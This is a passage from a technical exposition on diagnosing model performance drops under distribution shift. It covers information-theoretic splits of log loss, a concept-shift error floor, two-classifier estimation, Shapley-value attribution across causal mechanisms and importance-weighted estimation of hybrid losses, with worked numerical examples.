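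The split also depends on the factorisation, as it did for the loss. We can equally write I(XY; E) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y). In the infection test example, where only prevalence changed, the second term of this version is zero, but both terms of the covariate–concept version are positive.

### Where concept shift sets a floor on error

One of these quantities does have a direct link to error. Suppose that a single model serves several environments and cannot tell which one a case comes from. Let P(Y | X) be the pooled conditional, the outcome distribution at each input when all of the environments are mixed together. For every case,

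ln (P(y | x, e) / q(y | x)) = ln (P(y | x) / q(y | x)) + ln (P(y | x, e) / P(y | x))

Averaging over all cases in all environments gives

average mismatch = E[KL(P(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | X))] + I(Y; E | X)

The first term on the right is the model's mismatch to the pooled conditional, which a better model could reduce to zero. The second term does not depend on the model, so it is a lower bound on the average excess loss of any predictor without access to the environment. Federici and colleagues derive this equation for two environments while proving a bound on the sum of training and test error. Slavutsky and Blei (2026) prove it for a population of environments in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*.

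In the worked example, the original model has a mismatch of 0 in the source and 0.061 in the target, an average of 0.031. Of this, 0.013 is mismatch to the pooled conditional and 0.018 is the floor. The pooled rate at a is 0.833, because two thirds of the pooled cases with input a come from the source. A model that predicts 0.833 has a mismatch of 0.015 in the source and 0.022 in the target, and the average of the two is the floor. Its probabilities are much more accurate than the original model's in the target but somewhat less accurate in the source.

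The floor applies to the average over environments, so it does not limit what a model can achieve in one of them. A hospital that needs a model only for its own patients can retrain on its own data and reach zero mismatch. The floor also applies only to the excess loss. Dong and colleagues note that the KL term equals the whole log loss only if the inputs and the environment together determine the outcome. Otherwise, the log loss also includes irreducible uncertainty.

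Slavutsky and Blei give the example of hospitals that use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia. The same chest X-ray may then receive different labels, and no model given only the image can match both. Adding the hospital as an input removes the irreducible loss from this disagreement, as does adding whatever accounts for the difference, if it is known. A cause that nobody has recorded needs separate treatment.

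Inputs that partly reveal the environment lower the floor but don't remove it. In a simulation by Slavutsky and Blei, the outcome is the sum of a causal input c, an environment effect αe, and noise. The input c varies around e, and a second input s is a noisy measurement of αe. When every variance is 1, the floor is ½ ln(1 + α²/(2 + α²)). This is 0.144 nats at α = 1 and never exceeds 0.347 nats, however strongly the environment affects the outcome, because the noise in s stays fixed as α grows.

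They also fitted a neural network that models the environment effect as random and averages over it. Its excess loss was almost at the floor for every α. Ordinary training, and methods that look for a relation common to all environments, did clearly worse as α increased. The simulation suited their model because the environment only added a constant to each outcome. When the effect also depended on c, their model still did best, but its excess loss was no longer at the floor at small α.

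### Estimating the uncertainty and the mismatch

The total log loss is easy to estimate from labelled cases, but its two parts are not. Federici and colleagues point out that the observed loss is the mismatch plus an unknown entropy. This entropy generally differs between source and target, so subtracting one loss from the other does not cancel it.

If the inputs take only a few values, an analyst can estimate the true rates by counting. Otherwise, the usual approach is to train a flexible reference model in each environment. Suppose the reference model trained on target data has a held-out log loss of 0.66, and the deployed model has a loss of 0.71 on the same data. Apart from sampling error, the irreducible uncertainty is then at most 0.66, and the deployed model's mismatch is at least 0.05. Both figures are bounds because the reference model has some mismatch of its own.

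These one-sided limits do not bound the *change* in uncertainty. A developer often has far more labelled data from the source than from the target, so the source reference will usually fit better. The target's outcomes will then look noisier than they are, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that retraining cannot help. Training both references on samples of the same size reduces this problem.

Another option, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe, is to average the entropy of the reference's own predictions. This estimate can be too high or too low. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Evaluation Framework for Benchmark and Model Diagnosis in Knowledge Tracing*, used such an estimate for models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They first tested their reference, which predicts from recent answers, on two artificial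 sequences. For answers generated by fair coin flips, the estimate was 0.986 bits, compared with a true entropy of 1 bit. When each answer repeated the previous one 95% of the time, the estimate was 0.318 bits, compared with a true value of about 0.29.

The errors can be much larger on real data. In one of Jiang and colleagues' datasets, the reference placed about 75% of cases in its most uncertain band. Adding a neural network raised accuracy in that band by almost 9 percentage points, so some of the apparent uncertainty was reducible. They therefore treat their estimate as a model-dependent proxy and do not claim it is the true limit.

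### Estimating concept shift with two classifiers

The floor I(Y; E | X) is easier to estimate, because it is a difference between two losses that one can observe. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, an August preprint, calls it the Conditional Jensen–Shannon Discrepancy, or CJSD, and estimates it as follows:

1. Pool equal numbers of cases from the two datasets and label each with the dataset it came from.
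2. Train one classifier to predict the dataset from the inputs x, and a second to predict it from x and the outcome y.
3. Measure both log losses on held-out cases and subtract the second from the first.

The difference in log loss between the two classifiers shows how much the outcome helps to identify the dataset once the inputs are known. In the worked example, the best classifier that uses only x has a log loss of 0.607 and the best one that uses both x and the outcome has a log loss of 0.589, which gives the 0.018 found above. Subtracting 0.607 from ln 2 gives the covariate term, 0.086. Both classifiers score the same cases, so the case-by-case differences in loss also provide a confidence interval for the average difference.

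The design avoids a problem with the more obvious method of training an outcome model on each dataset and testing it on the other. If the inputs differ, each model has to extrapolate, and its errors look like concept shift. In one of Oda's tests, the relation between inputs and outcome was the same in both datasets. As the inputs in the two datasets moved apart, the score from swapping models rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while CJSD stayed within 0.002 of zero.

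Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, built from synthetic data and two public datasets, to test whether they scored pairs with concept shift higher than pairs with only covariate shift. CJSD and an older method that estimates the same quantity from each case's nearest neighbours both had an AUC of 1.0. The other eight had AUCs between 0 and 0.90. Measures of distance between input distributions scored 0 because they respond only to covariate shift.

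The author constructed these shifts, so the comparison shows that the method works under known conditions but is weaker evidence of how it handles the mixed shifts found in practice. Some evidence comes from INSECTS, a data stream with documented changes in temperature. CJSD was between 0.13 and 0.24 nats across the changes and at most 0.03 nats between periods with the same conditions.

The first and second classifiers' log losses exceed the best possible by ε₁ and ε₂, so the estimate tends towards the true value plus ε₁ minus ε₂. A poor first classifier can therefore create a false signal of concept shift, and a poor second one can hide a real shift. Oda produced a false signal of 0.024, larger than the real concept shift in the worked example, by giving a linear first classifier a shift that it could not represent. More flexible classifiers removed the false signal.

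Like DISDE, this method is limited when the two datasets' inputs overlap little. The concept term, CJSD, cannot exceed ln 2 minus the covariate term, so if the inputs alone almost identify the dataset, CJSD will be close to zero whether or not the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. Oda recommends drawing no conclusion in such cases.

### What fails in high dimensions

Nearest-neighbour methods are the first to fail as the number of inputs grows, because all cases become roughly equally far apart and a case's nearest neighbours are no longer similar to it. Oda tested this by adding uninformative inputs to a task with two informative ones, using 6,000 cases in each dataset. The nearest-neighbour estimate separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly with up to 32 inputs, but its AUC fell to 0.72 with 64 inputs and to chance with 256. Doubling each dataset to 12,000 cases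 did not help.

CJSD with random forests remained perfect up to 128 inputs. With gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, and 12,000 cases per dataset, it was perfect even with 512. But the estimates shrank towards zero as inputs were added, so they will understate the floor, though an analyst can still use them to rank pairs of datasets.

Broader tests of mutual information estimators also give reason for caution. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found that no class of estimator was best everywhere. They identify several basic obstacles, including high variance, numerical instability and, for estimators based on classifiers, a required sample size that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The sample size requirement matters less here, because the information about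 which of two environments a case comes from cannot exceed 0.693 nats, but it could matter with many environments.

### Squared loss and accuracy

The main results also hold for squared loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the split into uncertainty and mismatch for every proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For a binary outcome with true probability p and prediction q, the expected squared error is

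p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The worked example below uses three losses and changes the inputs first. For the error rate, the model predicts the outcome to which it assigns the higher probability.

| | Log loss | Squared error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.395 | 0.120 | 16% |
| New input mix | +0.139 | +0.060 | +12 points |
| Noisier outcomes at a | +0.114 | +0.048 | +8 points |
| Mismatch | +0.061 | +0.016 | 0 |
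| Target | 0.710 | 0.244 | 36% |

Mismatch accounts for 20% of the gap in log loss but 13% of the gap in squared error, because log loss penalises overconfidence more heavily. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) finds a similar difference on one small set of predictions, where mismatch makes up 43% of the log loss (0.48 of 1.12) and 37% of the squared error (0.26 of 0.71).

Squared loss also has a floor, given by a variance instead of mutual information. It is the variance of the true rate across environments at a given input, averaged over inputs. In the example, it is 0.0053. For continuous outcomes, this floor can be zero even when I(Y; E | X) is positive. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, explains that the best prediction under squared loss depends only on the average outcome at each input, whereas log loss depends on the whole distribution. If outcomes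 become more variable but their averages stay the same, squared error rises only because irreducible uncertainty does.

Neither the mismatch term nor the floor applies to accuracy. An analyst can still divide an error rate between inputs and relation, but each decision depends only on which outcome is more likely. Sevetlidis notes that true probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 call for the same decision. In the worked example, the model's probability at a is badly wrong in the target, but its decision there is still the best available. Refitting would lower the model's log loss but leave its error rate at 36%. A predictor without access to the environment also loses no accuracy in this example, although I(Y; E | X) is positive.

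A small mismatch can also reduce accuracy more than a large one. If the true rate falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and the model still predicts 0.51, the mismatch is only 0.0008 nats, but the model now predicts the less likely outcome and its error rate is 2 percentage points above the minimum. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by the square root of half their KL divergence, implies that the excess error rate is at most √(2 × mismatch). For the target in the worked example, this bound is 35 percentage points, while the actual excess is zero.

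## Sharing the gap among causal mechanisms with Shapley values

A causal graph usually contains more than two mechanisms, and the number of orders in which they could change grows quickly, from 2 for two mechanisms to 720 for six. Zhang and colleagues average over all the orders with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

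### The method step by step

The analyst supplies the causal graph. The method assumes that this graph is correct, that the data include every variable in it, and that the mechanisms can shift independently of each other. It has four steps:

1. Write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, one for each node of the graph. A node may be a single variable or a group of them, such as all the pixels of an image.
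2. Treat each mechanism as a player in a game. A coalition C is any set of mechanisms.
3. For each coalition, find the model's loss on the hybrid distribution that takes the mechanisms in C from the target and the others from the source. Subtract the source loss to get the coalition's value, v(C).
4. Average the amount that each mechanism adds when it joins, over all orders of joining.

The empty coalition has a value of zero, and the coalition of all mechanisms has a value equal to the gap. With n mechanisms, the share of mechanism j is

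share(j) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain j, and |C| is the number of mechanisms in C. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of C come before j. With three mechanisms, this is 1/3 when j comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways in which one other mechanism can precede it. Zhang and colleagues estimate the hybrid losses by reweighting source cases.

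An equivalent calculation is easier to do by hand. Each mechanism's own effect is its value when it changes alone. The interaction between two mechanisms is the effect of changing both minus their separate effects. For a larger set, the interaction is the effect of changing every member minus the members' separate effects and the interactions within all smaller subsets. A mechanism's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to.

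In the earlier Gaussian example, the mean of X moves from 0 to 2 and the slope falls from 1 to 0.5. Changing the inputs alone doesn't affect the error, changing the relation alone adds 0.25, and the interaction adds 1.0. Shapley values split the interaction equally between the two, so the inputs get 0.5 and the relation gets 0.75, which add up to the gap of 1.25.

### The properties of the shares

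Assuming exact hybrid losses, Zhang and colleagues prove four properties, including efficiency, which means that the shares add up to the gap. Under the null player property, a mechanism that is the same in both environments gets a share of zero. Relevance extends this to a mechanism whose change doesn't affect the loss, whichever other mechanisms have also changed.

The fourth property is that swapping the source and the target changes the sign of every share but not its size. The two-term formula lacks this property. In the Gaussian example, it attributes 1.25 to the relation in one direction and 0.25 in the other, in absolute value, while the Shapley value has size 0.75 in both. The property holds because both calculations use the same hybrids. Starting from the source and taking the mechanisms in C from the target gives the same hybrid as starting from the target and taking all the others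 from the source, so every difference in loss appears in both calculations with the same weight and the opposite sign.

Shapley's own axioms overlap with this list. Budhathoki and colleagues state them as efficiency, the null player property, additivity, and a different kind of symmetry, which requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

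Additivity means that if a quantity is the sum of two parts, an analyst can divide each part separately and add the results. This lets us apply the Shapley value to each part of the information-theoretic split of log loss. The following table shows the resulting division of the gap for the earlier example with inputs a and b, in nats, with each figure rounded separately.

| | Inputs | Relation | Total |
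|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible uncertainty | 0.082 | 0.171 | 0.253 |
| Mismatch | −0.031 | 0.092 | 0.061 |
| Log loss | 0.051 | 0.264 | 0.315 |

The changed relation accounts for most of the gap, but refitting the model could remove only the mismatch. The inputs' share of the mismatch is negative because input a, where the model's prediction is now wrong, is less common in the target.

### Attributing the loss and attributing the shift

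For the linear model f(x) = φx, Zhang and colleagues derive the shares as formulas. Write μ for the mean of X, θ for the true slope and σ² for the variance of X, with 0 for the source and 1 for the target. Then

inputs = ½(μ₁² − μ₀²) · [(θ₁ − φ)² + (θ₀ − φ)²]

relation = [σ² + ½(μ₀² + μ₁²)] · [(θ₁ − φ)² − (θ₀ − φ)²]

Both depend on φ, so the same shift produces different attributions for different models:

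| Model's slope φ | Inputs | Relation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The middle row illustrates relevance. The true slope has halved, but the model's slope of 0.75 is equally far from the old and new values, so the expected error at each x stays the same.

Budhathoki and colleagues attribute the change in the data, which does not depend on any model. The KL divergence between two joint distributions is exactly the sum of one term per mechanism, so their method needs no averaging over orders. In this example the terms are

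inputs = (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2σ²

relation = (θ₁ − θ₀)² (σ² + μ₁²) / 2τ²

where τ² is the variance of the noise in Y. With both variances equal to 1, the terms are 2 for the inputs and 0.625 for the relation. This reverses the ranking for the original model, whose loss rose more because of the relation. A developer who used the KL terms to decide what to investigate first would start with the inputs.

The second formula comes from Zhang and colleagues' appendix. The summary table in their main text has σ² in the denominator instead of τ². This is apparently a misprint, since the variance of Y at a given x is the noise variance, τ². The two versions agree when both variances are 1, but in their simulation σ² is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25, so the printed version would give half the correct value.

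Swapping the environments leaves the KL term for the inputs at 2 but lowers the term for the relation from 0.625 to 0.125, because the average is then taken over the source's smaller values of x. Budhathoki and colleagues defend the asymmetry for changes over time, where it is natural to ask how likely the new data are under the old model. A comparison between two hospitals in the same year has no such natural direction.

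They also have a second method, for changes in a single variable. The order of changes matters in this method, so they use the Shapley value to divide a change in the variable's distribution, or in a summary such as its mean, among the causal mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues' method is mathematically a special case of this one. If an analyst adds the loss to the graph as a variable calculated from the outcome and the model's inputs, the change in its mean is the performance gap. The rule for calculating the loss is the same in both environments, so that rule receives a share of zero.

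Budhathoki and colleagues applied the second method to 1994 American census data on 30,718 people to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation and both affect income. The method attributed almost all of the difference to the mechanism for occupation given education, and close to none to the other two mechanisms. The graph has only these three variables, so occupation's share also includes the effects of other differences between men and women with the same level of education, such as the subject they studied or the time they spent caring for relatives.

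Estimated mechanisms differ slightly between two samples even when the true ones are identical, so an unchanged mechanism receives a small share. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test whether each variable is independent of the environment once its parents are known. If the test finds no dependence, the analyst can fit one mechanism to the pooled data and set its share to zero. But the test may miss a real shift when the sample is small.

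### Why the gap cannot identify the graph

In Zhang and colleagues' two-direction example, the same gap belonged entirely to P(X) or entirely to P(Y), depending on which variable was the cause. A wrong arrow in the causal graph can therefore produce a seriously misleading attribution. Suppose that Y equals X plus noise, φ is 0.5, and the mean of X moves from 0 to 2. With the correct graph, the full gap of 1 is attributed to P(X) and none to P(Y | X). With the reversed graph, the players are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and both differ between the environments. Changing P(Y) alone raises the loss by 2.25, and changing P(X | Y) alone raises it by 0.25. Their Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. These still add up to 1, so the analyst could not detect the error from the total and would conclude that part of the shift had helped the model.

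Within one environment, a linear relation with normal noise fits either causal direction equally well. When X is the cause, X has variance 1 and Y has variance 2, and when Y is the cause, the variances are swapped. But an analyst would need outside knowledge to say which variable should vary more.

Data from two environments provide some further evidence. Here, one mechanism changed under the correct graph and two changed under the reversed graph, so someone who believes that mechanisms rarely change would prefer the correct graph. This argument does not help in the Gaussian example above, where both mechanisms change under either arrow. Algorithms that search for causal graphs face the same difficulty. Budhathoki and colleagues note that, without extra assumptions, such algorithms can only narrow the possibilities to a class of graphs that the data cannot distinguish.

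### Tests with known shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data in which they controlled the shifts. In the first, an attribute G predicts the outcome Y in the source, and two of the three inputs also depend on G. The model receives only the inputs. It learned to infer G, mainly from the third input, which had a weight of 1.99 compared with about 0.4 for each of the others.

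When the researchers changed only the mechanism for Y or only the one for the third input, the method attributed all of the change in accuracy to the mechanism they had changed. In a third test, they changed the mechanism for Y and also cut the link between the first input and Y. The method attributed the whole drop to the mechanism for Y, as they expected, because the model relies so little on the first input. In a fourth test, they changed the mechanisms for Y and the third input together, and the method gave both substantial shares. There is no independent figure to check these proportions against.

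The second test used coloured digits, which are common in research on distribution shift. The label marks whether a digit is below five, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. In the source, the colour matches the label 85% of the time. An ordinary neural network learned to use the colour. When the colour matched the label less often, the method attributed the network's whole loss of accuracy to the mechanism for colour. A second network, trained to do well on its worst-performing group, hardly used colour and lost almost no accuracy from this shift. It relied on the digit itself, so its accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers changed how many labels were wrong. In their graph, this is a change in the mechanism for the image given the label and colour.

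For the third test, an image generator produced faces with nine attributes, such as glasses and lipstick, and a model predicted the person's sex from the image. The researchers changed between one and six mechanisms at random, picked the same number of mechanisms with the largest shares, and counted how many of these they had changed. On average, the picks were 100% correct with one changed mechanism, 72% with two, and between 85% and 93% with three to six.

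A random choice among nine attributes would be right 11% of the time with one changed mechanism and 67% of the time with six, so the 91% score for six is less impressive than it looks. But some of the changes probably had no effect on accuracy. If so, the method was right to give them small shares, even though the test counted this as a mistake.

In a final experiment with the faces, the researchers changed how often men and women wear lipstick and how often people have their mouths open. Accuracy fell by up to 6 percentage points, and the method attributed most of the drop to lipstick. The share attributed to open mouths was small but grew when lipstick changed too, which shows that the method splits the effect of an interaction between the changes involved.

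All three tests check whether the method finds the right mechanisms, but they cannot show that it divides an interaction correctly, because knowing which mechanisms shifted does not determine how to divide their joint effect.

### Tests with wrong graphs

Zhang and colleagues also gave their method wrong sets of players. One set consisted of each variable's distribution on its own. With this set, the method attributed large amounts to the third input on the first dataset, even when that input's mechanism had not changed. On the coloured digits, it never attributed anything to colour, because half of the digits have each colour regardless of how often colour matches the label, so the distribution of colour alone does not change.

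Another set used the distribution of each variable given all of the others. The results were noisy, especially with several shifts, but the largest share usually went to the right variable. The researchers also reversed the arrow in the Gaussian setting when only P(Y | X) had changed. The method attributed none of the change to the inputs under the correct graph, but it attributed some to both mechanisms under the reversed graph.

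Zhang and colleagues say that attributions from a wrong graph may still be reasonable, but are not minimal. That is generous for the reversed arrow above, where one share was 1.5 times the whole gap. Budhathoki and colleagues leave open how robust their own method is to a wrong graph.

### Who should receive an interaction

Dividing interactions equally is a convention. In the Gaussian example, neither share equals the amount by which restoring the old inputs or the old relation would reduce the loss, and no additive rule could assign both reductions in full. With two mechanisms, an analyst can avoid the problem by reporting all four losses, but with six mechanisms there are 64 losses.

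The symmetry axiom already contains the equal division. If two mechanisms matter only in combination, each adds the same amount as the other to any coalition that contains neither, so the axiom requires equal shares. Defenders of the Shapley value point out that it is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms, but anyone who thinks one of the two mechanisms should get a larger share has a reason to reject symmetry.

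Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* that when the graph implies a unique causal order, the Shapley value averages over causally impossible orders. They would change the cause first and then its effect. They work at Amazon, and two of them also worked on the method of Budhathoki and colleagues.

They start from the metric tree, which companies use to explain changes in business figures. Revenue, for instance, is the price multiplied by the number of units sold. Suppose the price rises from 10 to 12 and sales fall from 100 units to 80, so revenue falls from 1,000 to 960. An ordinary metric tree attributes +200 to the price (2 × 100) and −240 to the number of units sold (−20 × 12). This ignores the effect of the price on sales.

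Suppose that earlier data show that each increase of 1 in the price reduces sales by 5 units. At the new price, we would then expect sales of 90. Zhou and colleagues attribute only the unexplained loss of 10 units to the mechanism for sales:

| Method | Price | Units sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric tree | +200 | −240 | −40 |
| Metric tree with the causal link | +80 | −120 | −40 |
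| Shapley value with the same graph | +70 | −110 | −40 |

The last row assumes that sales have fallen by the same 10 units at every price. Including the causal link accounts for most of the correction, and choosing between a fixed order and an average over orders matters much less here.

The same idea applies to a model's average loss. The rule for weighted averages first changes each subgroup's share while keeping the old losses, then changes the losses, which is the first version of the two-term formula. In the Gaussian example, it would attribute the full 1.25 to the relation and none to the inputs.

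Zhou and colleagues support their rule with simulations. Their rule and the Shapley value both agreed with the true contributions when only one factor changed, but their rule was closer than the Shapley value when both factors changed. However, they define a variable's true contribution as the change that remains after its cause has changed, so their rule's advantage follows largely from that definition.

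Every order is probably possible, too. A patient's age comes before the treatment, but a hospital's treatments could still have changed before its patients became older on average. Budhathoki and colleagues treat mechanisms as autonomous, meaning that any of them can change without the others. An analyst who knows that the treatment changed first has a good reason to use that order, which may be the reverse of the order in the graph. A fixed order also loses the symmetry between source and target.

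*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes asymmetric Shapley values as averaging only over orders that place every cause before its effects. If the graph allows only one such order, they give the same result as changing the mechanisms in that order.

### Splitting a mechanism in two

The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the variables. In the Gaussian example, suppose that X is the sum of two independent measurements, and that the mean of each moves from 0 to 1. The data, the model and the gap are the same as before, but there are now three mechanisms. Changing the relation together with one of the two means raises the loss by 0.5. The Shapley value of the relation is therefore

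(0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25) / 3 = 0.667

and each measurement receives 0.292. The inputs' combined share has risen from 0.5 to 0.583 only because the analyst recorded them separately.

The effect can be much larger if the loss rises only when every mechanism has changed. Splitting the inputs into nine mechanisms then raises their combined share from one half to nine tenths. Most real graphs involve choices about how to group variables. Zhang and colleagues' graph for intensive care, for example, puts seven laboratory measurements and similar variables into a single node.

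The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, removes this dependence. It divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. If the two measurements form one group, they receive 0.25 each and the relation keeps its 0.75. The analyst must still choose the groups, but can do so before seeing the results and then add detail within a group without changing the other groups' shares. *Shapley Flow* (2020), a method that assigns credit to a graph's arrows instead of its nodes, includes the Owen value as a special case.

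### Following the loss along the arrows

An older population may increase a model's loss because age affects vital signs, because it affects the risk of death directly, or both. The Shapley value for the age mechanism is a single number that doesn't separate these effects, but assigning credit to individual arrows in the causal graph can separate them.

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, divide this number with a method called the recursive Shapley value. In their example, two source variables X₁ and X₂ both change from 0 to 1. They affect three others, X₃ = 5X₁, X₄ = X₂ and X₅ = X₂, and the outcome is

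Y = X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ + 2X₅

which rises from 0 to 10. The method first divides the 10 between the source variables, giving 6 to X₁ and 4 to X₂. It then applies the Shapley value again to the arrows that leave each variable, by asking how much credit the variable would have received if some of its arrows had not transmitted the change. The 6 divides into 5 through X₃ and 1 directly to Y, and the 4 divides into 2 through X₄ and 2 through X₅.

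Singal and colleagues show that this is the only method in which the flow into each node equals the flow out, arrows that make no difference carry no flow, equivalent arrows carry equal flow, and the attribution is linear.

In a linear system, the recursive method gives the same answer as multiplying the coefficients along each path, so it is mainly useful when variables interact. Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, consider a case in which X₂ = X₁ and Y = X₁X₂. If X₁ changes from 0 to 1, so does Y. The standard direct effect, computed by changing X₁ while keeping X₂ at its old value, is zero. The standard indirect effect, computed by changing only X₂, is also zero, so together they explain none of the change in Y. The recursive method attributes half of the change to each path.

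This applies the same convention as before to arrows. Singal and Michailidis acknowledge that their properties are one of several ways to define a fair division after the event. In an example they borrow, 100 fishermen all overfish a lake, although 10 would have been enough to kill the fish. The Shapley value assigns each a hundredth of the responsibility. This seems fair because everyone behaved identically, but it doesn't show how to prevent the loss, since stopping any one fisherman would have saved no fish.

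These methods explain changes in the values of variables while the mechanisms stay fixed, but a performance gap can come from changes in the mechanisms. One can still apply them to the gap by giving each mechanism an extra parent that indicates its environment, since changing all of these indicators from source to target produces the gap. The first division of the gap gives the same shares as Zhang and colleagues' method, and later divisions trace each share through the graph. Unlike the original method, this requires the analyst to know how the variables would respond if only some arrows transmitted a change.

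### The cost of computing the shares

An exact calculation for n mechanisms needs the loss on 2ⁿ hybrids, which is 32 for five mechanisms and about 17 billion for 34. The number of models that Zhang and colleagues have to fit grows only in proportion to n. For large graphs, they recommend approximations, such as averaging over a random sample of orders. Leaving out mechanisms that have not changed does not affect the other shares, so if only five of the 34 have shifted, 32 hybrids are enough.

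Zhou and colleagues report that Budhathoki and colleagues' method took minutes on a system with 34 variables and a year of daily data, and more than ten minutes with confidence intervals. Their method took 1.6 seconds to compare two years of data and was about 400 times faster than the Shapley method. The difference in speed matters for a dashboard that managers consult all day, but much less for a hospital that investigates a failing model once or twice a year.

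The amount of data may be a tighter limit. Zhou and colleagues found that comparisons between months, with about 30 daily observations each, gave unstable attributions even when the graph was correct, so they had to compare years in their real-world tests. A model evaluation usually has one record per patient instead of one per day, but a new hospital may still have few patients.

### Where the graph could come from

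Knowing the causal graph is the hardest requirement to meet. Zhou and colleagues point out that with m variables there are up to 2 to the power m(m − 1) ways to place the arrows, which is over a billion for six variables. This count includes graphs with loops, which the Shapley method does not allow, and subject knowledge rules out many others. But in their simulations, the Shapley method failed when the graph had wrong or missing arrows. Their own method needs causal knowledge only for the links that the analyst adds to the metric tree, but it assumes that no other links exist.

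Part of the graph may already exist in the software around the model. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the graph from the steps that process the data. If a program calculates one quantity from another, the direction of the arrow between them is certain. In the paper's example, a company predicts which customers will leave and sends them offers. An engineer would start with a small graph of features, predictions and decisions, and use Shapley values to find which of these first went wrong.

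If the features are responsible, the engineer would examine a more detailed graph of the data pipeline, with nodes for problems such as parsing errors and outdated tables. The engineer would turn to customers' behaviour only if these failed to explain the shift. Leest and colleagues have outlined this approach but not yet evaluated it. It helps most with software faults, such as the failed join in the music service, because engineers know how the software's parts are connected. For the effects of age on vital signs and death, they still need medical knowledge to draw the graph's arrows.

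## Estimating loss under combinations that were never observed

Dividing a gap among five mechanisms requires 32 distributions, but the analyst has samples from only two, the source and the target. The analyst can estimate the loss on the other 30, which are hybrids, by reweighting real cases, predicting the loss with regressions, or combining the two methods.

### Reweighting real cases

Zhang and colleagues use importance weights. A source case gets a large weight if cases like it are more common in the hybrid than in the source, and a small one if they are rarer. The exact weight is the case's density under the hybrid divided by its density under the source. Both densities are products of mechanisms, and every mechanism outside the coalition C (the set of mechanisms taken from the target) is the same in both and cancels. What remains is

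w_C = product over j in C of P₁(x_j | parents) / P₀(x_j | parents)

with 0 for the source and 1 for the target. The average of w_C × loss over the source cases estimates the loss on the hybrid.

In the toy intensive-care example, patients aged 75 or under make up 70% of the source and 50% of the target. Each younger source patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and each older one 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The weighted average loss is 0.10375, which matches the earlier figure for target ages with source mortality. If the mortality mechanism also changes, the weight of an older patient who died is multiplied by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which brings it to 2.5.

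Reweighting can also start from target cases. For a coalition that contains four of five mechanisms, this requires one ratio instead of the product of four needed when starting from source cases.

### Density ratios from classifiers

Densities are hard to estimate when there are many variables, but the weights need only their ratios, and a classifier that tells source cases from target cases can supply those. Pool the two samples and let D be 1 for target cases and 0 for source cases. Write x for the value of one variable and pa for the values of its parents. By Bayes' rule,

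P(x | pa, D = 1) = P(D = 1 | x, pa) · P(x | pa) / P(D = 1 | pa)

and the same holds with D = 0. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(x | pa) and leaves

ratio = odds(D = 1 | x, pa) / odds(D = 1 | pa)

where the odds are the probability that D is 1 divided by the probability that it is 0. The upper odds come from a classifier whose inputs are the variable and its parents, and the lower odds from one whose inputs are the parents alone. If the variable has no parents, the lower odds are simply the target's sample size divided by the source's.

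Suppose the toy example has 1,000 patients from each hospital. The pooled data contain 300 older patients from the source and 500 from the target, so the odds that an older patient comes from the target are 1.67. Among older patients who died, 60 come from the source and 150 from the target, so the odds are 2.5. Dividing 2.5 by 1.67 gives 1.5, the mortality ratio found above.

Each mechanism needs at most two classifiers, or one if its variable has no parents. Mechanisms can share classifiers, so the total is often lower. In the first synthetic test by Zhang and colleagues, the five mechanisms need only six classifiers, and products of their ratios give the weights for all 32 coalitions. They train the classifiers on 75% of each sample and calculate the Shapley values on the other 25%. In one sentence of their appendix, they give the second classifier's input as the variable itself, but their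 formula requires the variable's parents.

Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, also describe a way to estimate a ratio without a classifier. It looks for the function m that minimises

E₀[m(X)²] − 2 E₁[m(X)]

If α is the true ratio, E₁[m] equals E₀[αm], so this quantity is E₀[(m − α)²] minus a constant. Minimising it therefore fits m to the ratio by least squares, even though we don't observe the ratio for any case.

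### How large weights use up the sample

When the shift is large, a few cases receive most of the weight. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision. With n source cases and weights that average 1, it is about n divided by the average squared weight.

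For a normal variable with variance 1 whose mean moves from 0 to δ, the weight is

w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2)

Its average over the source is 1 and its average square is exp(δ²), so the effective sample size is about n / exp(δ²).

| Shift in the mean (δ) | Average squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 368 |
| 1.5 | 9.49 | 105 |
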